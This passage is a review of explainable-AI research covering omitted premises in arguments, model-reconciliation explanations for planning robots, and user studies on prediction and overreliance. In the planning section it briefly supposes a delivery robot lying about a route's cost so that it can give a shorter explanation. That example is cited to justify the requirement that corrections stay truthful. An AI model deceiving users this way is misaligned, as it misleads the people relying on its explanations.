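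The wife decodes the remark using her own estimates of what the two of them share. She looks for statements that she rates above her own threshold and that, added to the forecast, entail the claim without contradiction. If several sets would do, she sets aside the statements they have in common, compares the lowest-rated remaining statement in each set, and prefers the set where that rating is highest. Black and Hunter based this on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for the most useful interpretation that takes the least effort.

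Speakers can leave out the claim too. Someone who is offered coffee and answers "It will keep me awake" may mean yes or no, depending on whether they want to sleep. This matters less for explainable AI, because users normally know the system's output, which is the claim, and are asking for the premises.

### How a listener rebuilds a different argument

Decoding can fail without either person noticing. In one of Black and Hunter's abstract examples, the speaker omits a premise that the listener does not regard as shared, and the listener finds another way to the same claim. The umbrella case can illustrate it. Suppose the couple often walk in the rain without an umbrella, so the wife gives *r → u* a value of only 0.5, well below her threshold of 0.9. But she is certain they both know that her sister borrows an umbrella whenever the report predicts rain. With *s* for "your sister will want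 to borrow an umbrella", she rebuilds this argument:

| | Premises | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the husband means | r, r → u | u |
| What he says | r | u |
| What his wife rebuilds | r, r → s, s → u | u |

Her version is valid and leads to the right claim. She takes the umbrella, and her husband has every reason to think she understood him. The difference will show only on a wet day when her sister is away and she leaves the umbrella at home.

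In another of their examples, the speaker states two facts that entail the claim only together, but the listener already believes that one of them is enough. The lender's letter could be misread in this way even if it mentioned both low income and missed payments. An applicant who already believes that missed payments alone disqualify people could keep that belief and treat the remark about income as an aside. To rule this out, the lender would have to add that neither cause was enough by itself.

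The lender's mention of income is a clue for an attentive reader, because by Grice's maxim the lender had no reason to mention it if the payments had settled the matter. Black and Hunter's decoding procedure does not use this clue, because it accepts a rebuilt argument even when some of the premises are superfluous.

Black and Hunter prove that if the speaker and listener have the same estimates and the same threshold, the speaker's intended argument is among those the listener could rebuild. The listener is certain to arrive at the right claim, but may do so through a different argument that ranks equally high. This guarantee is weak for explanations of AI systems, since the user knew the claim before asking. Within this framework, only a speaker who states every premise can be sure that the listener ends up with the intended argument.

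Real speakers and listeners rarely have identical estimates. According to Mailly, a speaker can go wrong by misjudging what the listener shares or by choosing a bad threshold. Either mistake can lead the listener to object to a premise that the speaker never used. If the wife replies that her sister is on holiday, her husband will realise that she has misunderstood him and can explain what he meant. Black and Hunter likewise suggest that speakers should lower their estimate for an omitted premise when the listener questions the argument, but this works only if the listener notices that something is wrong.

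### Missing premises from a language model

Black and Hunter's method can find a missing premise only if someone has already written it down in logic. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, get the missing premises from a language model, DeepSeek v3.2. They give it a premise and a claim and ask for one, two or three short steps connecting them. Other software translates all the sentences into logical formulas, treats expressions with sufficiently similar meanings as identical, and checks whether the claim now follows.

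They tested this on two collections of incomplete arguments and stories, ANLI and ARCT. In one ANLI example, Jane is a piano teacher who spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing premise, supplied with the story, is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the software correctly found that the claim followed, out of 250 cases for each figure.

| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
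|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The one supplied with the collection | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step from the language model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated steps clearly helped the software. However, the language model was given the claim and told to reach it, so the results do not show that it found the premise a speaker had in mind. The premises supplied with the collections made almost no difference, although a person can easily see why a teacher with no lessons might spend the morning reading. The figures therefore show how many steps this software needs, and a human reader may need fewer or different ones.

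The software's own check also skips steps. It can treat "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same statement because their similarity score is high enough, without stating the premise that walking is a kind of moving.

Later in the year, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) applied the method to 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The software had to decide whether one statement supported the other, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Accuracy rose from 42.6% without generated premises to 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the researchers had told the language model in advance whether each pair involved support or contradiction, and they generated no premises for unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore tested whether the software could confirm a known relationship,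 which is easier than discovering one.

One of their examples shows that more than one argument can fill the same gap. The premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When asked for a single step between the two, the language model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for several, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases gases that pollute the air and harm people's health. In the longer argument the smell is a symptom of something worse, but in the shorter one it is the problem itself, so someone who accepted the shorter one might be satisfied with a landfill that masked the smell.

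Neither paper involved human readers. It remains unknown whether people would supply the same premises themselves, or whether seeing them would improve anyone's understanding.

### Correcting the user's model

Work on robot planning takes a different approach to omission. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that earlier planning programs explained themselves in a "soliloquy", justifying each plan by their own model of the world. Such an explanation may not help a user with a different model. They propose that the program should find the differences between the two models and correct the ones that make its plan look wrong.

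A planning program searches for the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal. Its model contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the cost, requirements and effects of each. The program also has an estimate of the user's model. If its plan is the cheapest in both models, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user needs no explanation. Otherwise, it looks for a set of corrections that satisfies this condition:

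C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here π is the program's plan and M̂ is the user's model after the corrections. The left side is the plan's cost in that model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Chakraborti and colleagues call a set of corrections complete if it meets this condition, and they call the smallest complete set a minimally complete explanation.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel to an office upstairs, and it takes the stairs, at a cost of 8. The user believes that the corridor to a ramp is open, which would make that route cost 5, and that the lift is fast, with a cost of 6. In fact, rubble blocks the corridor, and the lift is slow, with a cost of 12.

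| What the robot tells the user | Corridor | Lift | Stairs | Best route in the user's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6 | 8 | corridor |
| The corridor is blocked | impossible | 6 | 8 | lift |
| The lift costs 12 | 5 | 12 | 8 | corridor |
| Both facts | impossible | 12 | 8 | stairs |

The user needs both facts. If they ask why the robot didn't use the corridor, "because it is blocked" answers the question correctly but leaves them expecting the robot to take the lift. Completeness requires the plan to be at least as good as every alternative in the user's model, including those the user has not mentioned.

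Now suppose the user also thinks a storeroom door is open when it is locked. The door is not on any of the three routes, so the robot can leave it out and still give a complete explanation. The next day the user sends the robot to a workshop, expecting it to go through the storeroom at a cost of 3. It goes round the outside of the building instead, at a cost of 7. Although the explanation of the first trip was complete, it did not enable the user to predict this route.

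Chakraborti and colleagues defend such omissions by comparing them to teaching, since schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The comparison doesn't suit users who believe they now understand the robot, because, unlike students who go on to the next course, they have no later lesson to correct the simplification.

The corrections also don't include reasons. The user learns that the lift costs 12, but not whether the cause is a queue that will soon clear or a worn motor. As with the tetracycline rule, someone who knows only the fact cannot tell when it will stop applying.

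The method also leaves users to infer the best plan themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that a person with the corrected model can do this as well as the program can. That assumption is reasonable for a choice among three routes, but not among thousands of possible plans. Oregon State's participants had trouble predicting what even a simple game-playing program would do.

Every correction must agree with the program's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the program could deceive the user. The delivery robot could even shorten its explanation by lying, replacing two true statements with one false one. If it claimed that the stairs cost only 4, they would have a lower cost than both the corridor and the lift in the user's model.

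The robot can also do what the user expects, even at a higher cost. Researchers call such a plan explicable. The delivery robot could report that the corridor is blocked and then take the lift, at a cost of 12 instead of 8. It makes one fewer correction this way, but the user still thinks the lift has a cost of 6 and may wonder why the parcel is late.

### When a new fact undoes an explanation

A minimally complete explanation can fail when the user learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a real robot, the Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know about either requirement, so they see no point in tucking the arm. The smallest explanation is that the robot can only move with its arm tucked in.

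Later, the user finds out that the robot also has to lower its torso. Tucking in the arm does this automatically, but the user doesn't know that, so they expect a separate step for it. The original plan looks wrong again, although the user now knows more about the robot.

A monotonic explanation avoids this problem because it stays complete whatever other differences the user discovers. For the Fetch, the shortest one has two facts: the robot has to lower its torso before moving, and tucking in the arm lowers the torso. But the explanation stays complete only for one plan, so it would not have helped the delivery robot's user, whose mistake about the storeroom had no bearing on the first trip.

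Chakraborti and colleagues compared the lengths of the two kinds of explanation on standard planning problems. They simulated each user by randomly deleting parts of the program's model.

| Type of problem | Differences between the models | Facts in the smallest complete explanation | Facts in the smallest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Operating a rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
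| Delivering packages | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

In the first two types of problem, most of the user's mistakes were irrelevant to the plan, so the program could leave them out. In the third, almost every difference mattered. The search for the smallest explanation also became much slower as the models differed more. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A robot working with someone who knows little about it would therefore have the most to explain and take the longest to find an explanation. Real people's mistakes may follow patterns that random deletions do not reproduce.

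### Tests on people

In an empirical study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) examined whether people explain plans in this way. The participants, mostly students, played a robot searching a building after a disaster. They had an accurate map and a planned route, while their teammate's map was wrong about where rubble blocked the way. For each of 12 plans, they marked corrections on the teammate's map to show that the route was possible and the best one.

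Twelve participants received only these instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find the smallest set of corrections on a simple map, but these participants mostly did so only when asked to be brief. This fits poorly with the finding that people naturally select a few causes, although marking a map takes little effort and nobody was short of time.

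Most participants agreed that the corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient, and many added written comments. The corrections supply premises but not the reasoning from those premises to the plan, which may be part of what participants felt was missing.

In a second study, participants took the user's role and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available or merely workable. This is a fair test of whether someone understands the plan in front of them, but not of whether they could predict the robot's next plan, where leaving out a detail like the storeroom door would matter.

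A plan may also have more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of these more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting corrections is therefore not enough to choose the best explanation for a person.

### Learning what the user knows

All these methods depend on an estimate of what the user believes. In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the program had the user's model, in the same format as its own. According to *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the program can use past interactions to approximate the user's model, and in the worst case this approximation may be empty.

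When a program cannot determine what the user believes, it can include more in its explanation. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method, published by Sreedharan in 2018, for finding explanations that work for a set of possible user models. If the delivery robot cannot tell whether the user knows about the blocked corridor, it mentions the blockage. But each additional uncertainty about the user can add another fact, and the explanation can become too long to be useful.

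The 2021 paper's own method relies less on guessing. The user asks a contrastive question, which the program treats as an extra restriction on the plan. Someone who asks why the robot didn't take the lift could learn that making it do so would raise the plan's cost from 8 to 12. The question also shows what the user expected. However, users have to think of the right question, and a user who believes a storeroom door is open won't ask about it.

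Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose in *Finding Uncommon Ground* that a household robot should remember its interactions with each user. They use "common ground" for whatever the robot and user both know, even if neither knows that the other knows it. Everything else is "uncommon ground", and when the robot's behaviour surprises its user, the reason should lie in the uncommon ground.

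In their example, a robot has helped someone bake a birthday cake and has put it on the patio table. The user asks why it is outside. The robot reasoned that the icing has to stay cool, that the cake is too big for the fridge, and that the patio is cool today. "It needs to stay cool" would be a poor answer, since the user already knows that. The robot should mention the fridge or the weather, depending on which one the user is unaware of. A method that always picked the last step of the reasoning, or the most specific rule, would give every user the same answer.

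Spillner and colleagues' robot would score each fact and rule it used. In their illustration, a fact gets three stars if the user told it to the robot, two if the robot knows the user has noticed it, and one if the user has gone along with it in the past. The robot then mentions whatever has the fewest stars. In this case it mentions the temperature on the patio, because it has no sign that the user knows about it. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype could not have distinguished in this way between two users with the same expertise rating.

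The single star is the weak point, because a rule can earn it when the user merely does not object to the robot acting on it. Users may stay silent because they agree, because they did not notice, or because they misunderstood what the robot was doing. The husband with the umbrella would make the same mistake if he counted his wife's agreement as evidence that she shared his premise. Mentioning only the item with the fewest stars can also leave out a fact the user needs, as with the delivery robot, whose user had to hear about both the corridor and the lift. Spillner and colleagues accept that there may be several points of disagreement, and they have not yet tested the proposal on users.

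Conversations could provide better evidence than silence of what an explanation can leave unsaid. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as journalists' interviews, chatbot logs and transcripts of the US Supreme Court. People asked follow-up questions and moved back and forth between asking for an explanation and arguing with it. The researchers used these patterns to write rules for a dialogue between a person and a program, then tested the rules against 101 further dialogues with 14 participants and found a close match.

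Under these rules, a dialogue can end when the listener acknowledges the explanation, or even straight after the explanation. People often talk this way, but "I see" is weak evidence that the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues mention an older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton that adds an examination, in which the speaker checks whether the explanation succeeded.

The delivery robot could examine the user by asking them to predict a route. Asking about the workshop would expose the user's mistake, since only someone who thinks the door is open will expect the robot to go through it. Asking about the parcel would not help, because a user who has heard about the corridor and the lift will answer "the stairs" whatever they believe about the storeroom. The robot can choose a question that exposes the mistake only if it already suspects that the user might be wrong about the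 door. If the mistake concerns something the robot's model does not represent, such as whether the robot avoids carpets, it will have no question to ask.

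## Whether explanations help users predict the system, 2018–2026

Researchers can judge an explanation by testing whether it helps users predict what a system will do. From 2018 onwards, several groups examined how well people thought they understood a system, how well they could predict its outputs, or both. Explanations often made people feel better informed, but few clearly improved their predictions.

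An explanation can fail to help users predict the system because it leaves out a step they need or because it contains more than they can take in. Adding detail would help with the first problem but make the second worse, so developers need to know which one they have, and many of the experiments don't distinguish between them.

### Confidence before and after a test

Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the overconfidence they found. In their 2002 experiments, they first taught participants to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants wrote explanations of zippers and other devices, answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's account of it before rating themselves again.

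Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise the reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate how well they understand things. People who can name a device's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, rarely practise explaining complex things, and have no clear idea what a complete explanation would include. A list of the features that influenced a model could easily encourage the same mistake, because it names the parts of a calculation without showing how they combine.

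The wording of the question may also matter. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. If people first rate how well they can use a device and later how well they know its mechanism, their ratings could fall even if they haven't discovered any gap in their knowledge.

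Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played lenders on a fictional platform, where a model estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. A table showed 16 loan requests, with each fact coloured to show how far it moved the estimate up or down from the average of 32%. In one request, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

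The colours represented Shapley values, which the widely used program SHAP calculates. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the facts could be added. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a model adds 40 points of risk for borrowers who are both self-employed and rural, and none for borrowers who are only one of these.

| Order | Effect of being self-employed | Effect of being rural |
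|---|---|---|
| Self-employed first | 0 | 40 |
| Rural first | 40 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 20 |

The two values add up to the correct total for a self-employed rural borrower. But the explanation omits the rule that the model adds points only for borrowers who are both self-employed and rural, so a reader might reasonably expect a self-employed borrower in a city to get 20 extra points, when the model would add none.

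Chromik and colleagues ran their study with 40 people under a moderator's supervision and 107 people working alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
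| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, the stage of the study accounted for about a fifth of the variation within each person's ratings. The explanations raised people's confidence, but by the end it had fallen below its level before they saw any. By then, the online group had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

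In the original experiments, people lost confidence when they had to write an explanation. In this study, that happened only when a moderator was present. The online participants spent less than half as long exploring the explanations and stayed confident until they saw their mistakes. Most people would lower their ratings after seeing bad results, so that later drop is weaker evidence of the illusion. Writing an explanation may reveal gaps in their understanding only to people who put some effort into it.

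Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. All six realised that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered simple patterns, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, and missed the effect of another fact, such as gender. Others expected each extra dependent to push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it did not.

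One would expect these mistakes if people were missing the rules for combining facts. But the table also had up to 112 coloured cells, so memory overload could have contributed. The study also cannot show whether the explanations helped, because everyone saw explanations before answering the prediction questions.

### Explanations with no content

People may feel that they understand a system even if its explanation tells them nothing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from an experiment at a library photocopier. When a stranger with a few pages asked to go first, 60% of people agreed, compared with 93% when the stranger added the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

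Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of an app that recommended meals for losing weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned, for example, that the app used age, weight and height to calculate how many calories a person needed. All 30 then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median ratings for three of these statements.

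| Statement | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanations made its workings more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood the processing, compared with six of the ten given real ones, although four of those six agreed strongly. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and nobody had to predict what the app would recommend. Still, the result suggests that researchers should compare a new explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise, they may attribute to its content an effect that any sentence containing "because" would have had.

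Poor explanations sometimes fail to persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), participants used an AI's help to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation may be most persuasive when it sounds reasonable and the user has little reason to question it.

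### A formula in full view

If missing steps were the only problem, people should do well when they can see the whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. Its simplest version used only two features:

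price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the full formula, while others saw only the predicted price. All participants saw the same apartments with the same details, and almost always the same predicted prices. Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be.

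In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, a large difference. People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same results.

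The eight-feature group had every number needed to calculate the prediction. Overload is the most likely reason for the result, although some people may not have bothered with the arithmetic. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, is based on the idea that a fully faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, make accurate prediction possible, but this is true only for a reader with enough time and attention to use it.

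Seeing the formula also made it harder for people to catch a large error. One apartment had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. For this apartment, the two-feature formula gives:

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, because the model did not account for how odd that combination is. On average, people who saw a formula stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's price than people who did not. The effect was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was larger in the second experiment. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

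People who could not see the formula had to guess how the model worked. They apparently assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they expected a lower price than it gave. Their prediction was wrong, but the lower figure may have helped them correct the model's mistake. People who had seen the two-feature formula expected the inflated price and may have started their own estimates from it.

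In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Seeing a formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the error, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment more carefully or had started from their own estimate.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing stage, so participants did not have a guess of the model's price in mind. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but this difference was not significant among those who saw the warning.

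Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of the model distracted people from the apartment. The results fit this account but do not prove it, because the warning would have helped anyone who had missed the odd layout, whatever the reason. A formula with three numbers also gives people little to read. People might instead have trusted the model more because they could follow it, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who had the eight-feature model without its formula, but the second experiment found no significant difference.

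An omitted premise also contributed. The formula assigns a value to each bathroom but does not state that this value makes sense only for ordinary layouts, much as the tetracycline rule left out the reason for its age limit. However, the omission alone cannot explain the difference, because people without the formula also lacked that premise and did better.

### Which explanations improve prediction

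Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared several kinds of explanation in tests designed to isolate their effect. They pointed out that earlier tests had often shown people an explanation of the output they had to predict, which could give away the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's estimated probability. Nobody had compared people's predictions with and without explanations of the same examples.

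The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right on half of the test cases, so students could not reliably predict a model's output just by giving the true answer.

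In one test, which Hase and Bansal call forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, counterfactual simulation, students saw a case and the model's output, and predicted its output for an edited version of the case. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original output.

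Before seeing explanations, students predicted 70.7% of outputs correctly for the income data and 62.7% for the film reviews. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, for both tests combined, with 95% margins of error.

| Method | What students saw | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The weights of five features | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
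| Anchor | A condition under which the output would probably stay the same | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that would reverse the output | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Prototype | A similar known case and the features that mattered | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Only LIME's effect on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, but no method clearly improved forward predictions. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance would produce about one. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed useful gains, so it does not show that the other methods fail.

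Students rated how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. The ratings did not help predict who would answer correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A developer who chose explanations by their ratings could easily have picked the composite, which was among the highest-rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

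One film review shows how an explanation can omit information users need to predict a model's output. The original review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version called the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model classified it as negative. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Anchor's explanation was that the review would probably stay positive as long as it contained "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, and the explanation gave no information about what would happen without it.

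LIME's explanation of the same review was misleading rather than incomplete. It gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that the edit changed, so a careful reader would have wrongly expected the output to stay the same.

Memory may explain why accuracy on the forward test was harder to improve. Students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. The prototype method helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on the screen. This suggests that its explanations contained useful information that students could not retain.

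The composite supplied more information than any single method, but on the income data it did no better than no explanation, while LIME alone helped. Either overload or chance could explain this result. Overload would fit Oregon State's finding that players with both kinds of explanation predicted some decisions worse. But the margins of error for LIME and the composite overlap, and the composite included only the final step of one of its parts.

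### What experts read into standard tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists, who build and check models for a living, are better able to fill in what an explanation leaves out. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and plots each one as a curve.

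The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts income. They had altered the data to include faults that are common in practice. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This made predicted income spike at 38. Only 4 of the 11 raised doubts about the spike. One of the other seven wrote that the reason was unclear but "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants identified about 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

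Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. When asked what the score on a plot of a single prediction meant, 5.6% explained it accurately and another 16.4% partly. More than half did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook the score for the prediction itself. Only 1.9% gave an accurate answer about the plots of the model's overall behaviour.

In about half the surveys, the researchers had rearranged the names of the features so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. Participants who received these surveys had less confidence in the model, but were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, or less willing to put the model into use. Some made up stories to fit the false plots. One argued that it made sense for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job to have a high income.

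The plots did not define the score, but every participant received a tutorial that did. The study cannot show whether people overlooked this definition, forgot it or found it too hard. Some trusted the software anyway. One participant who had not fully understood the SHAP values wrote, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. People who felt they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so confidence was a better guide here than ratings were for Hase and Bansal. But the questions tested whether people could read a plot, for example by finding the third most important feature, not whether they could predict the model's outputs.

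Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. The novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. An expert may therefore be better at spotting a missing step but less inclined to explore a plot that looks normal.

### Varying how much an explanation contains

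Explanations that leave things out can mislead users even when they contain little information. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues on models that predict disease, people best understood a bar chart of feature importance and a picture of which inputs led to which output. They were also especially likely to read too much into these two. Overload is an unlikely cause, since people had no trouble understanding what was shown. An easy-to-follow explanation may give users less reason to wonder what it omits.

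One remedy is to anticipate the wrong inference a user might draw and choose explanations that prevent it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each fills gaps in the other. For instance, a bar chart showing how much body mass index matters could come with a counterfactual showing that a lower index would reduce one patient's predicted risk. The results for Hase and Bansal's composite show that adding explanations does not guarantee that users' predictions will improve, but a pair that targets one likely mistake might still work better than a general collection.

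Researchers can separate the effects of missing information from those of overload by keeping an explanation's content the same and varying how they present it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) did this with explanations of a model's training data. Some participants got a summary, while others got the details, either all at once or in stages, choosing when to see more.

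In one study, people who got all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who got a summary. Those who got the details in stages took in much more information than the summary groups but reported about the same mental effort. Both detailed versions had the same content, which suggests that people who got everything at once were overloaded rather than missing information. The study assessed only critiques, so a similar experiment with prediction questions would be needed to show whether people could also predict the model's behavior.

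Users preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them, so a developer who relied on that preference would choose the version that left out the most.

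## Whether explanations improve decisions, 2019–2026

A doctor who uses an AI system wants to make the right diagnosis, and predicting the system's output is at most a means to that. People might spot a wrong answer from the system's explanation without being able to predict its output, and those who can predict it might still accept its mistakes. Many experiments since 2019 have therefore measured people's decisions directly. Most found that explanations added little, but a few found clear benefits, and comparing these studies suggests when explanations are useful.

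### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, one group makes decisions alone, another sees an AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and deliberately include some wrong advice. They count how many decisions are correct and how often people accept wrong advice, which is called overreliance. Comparing the two groups that get advice shows the effect of the explanation.

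People's behaviour can change a lot without changing their accuracy. Suppose people judge whether each of 100 borrowers will repay, and an AI gives the right advice on 80 of them. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the correct answer.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Accepts wrong advice (out of 20) | 12 | 16 |
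| Agrees with the AI (out of 100) | 84 | 92 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |

In this invented case, users with the explanation make four more correct decisions when the advice is right and four fewer when it is wrong. Accuracy therefore stays at 80%, but overreliance rises from 60% to 80%.

The same change in behaviour would affect accuracy differently with another AI. Suppose people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the previous example. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the explanation would raise the accuracy of their decisions from 85% to 87.5%. If it were right only 60% of the time, accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look useful when it only makes people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

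### Explanations for right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in much of the early research, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations could produce complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

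In one study, 1,626 crowd workers did tasks chosen because people and the AI were about equally good at them. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer. Workers on the review tasks earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

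For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. The result was the same in the other two tasks.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right showed why. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes, which may have taught them to be wary.

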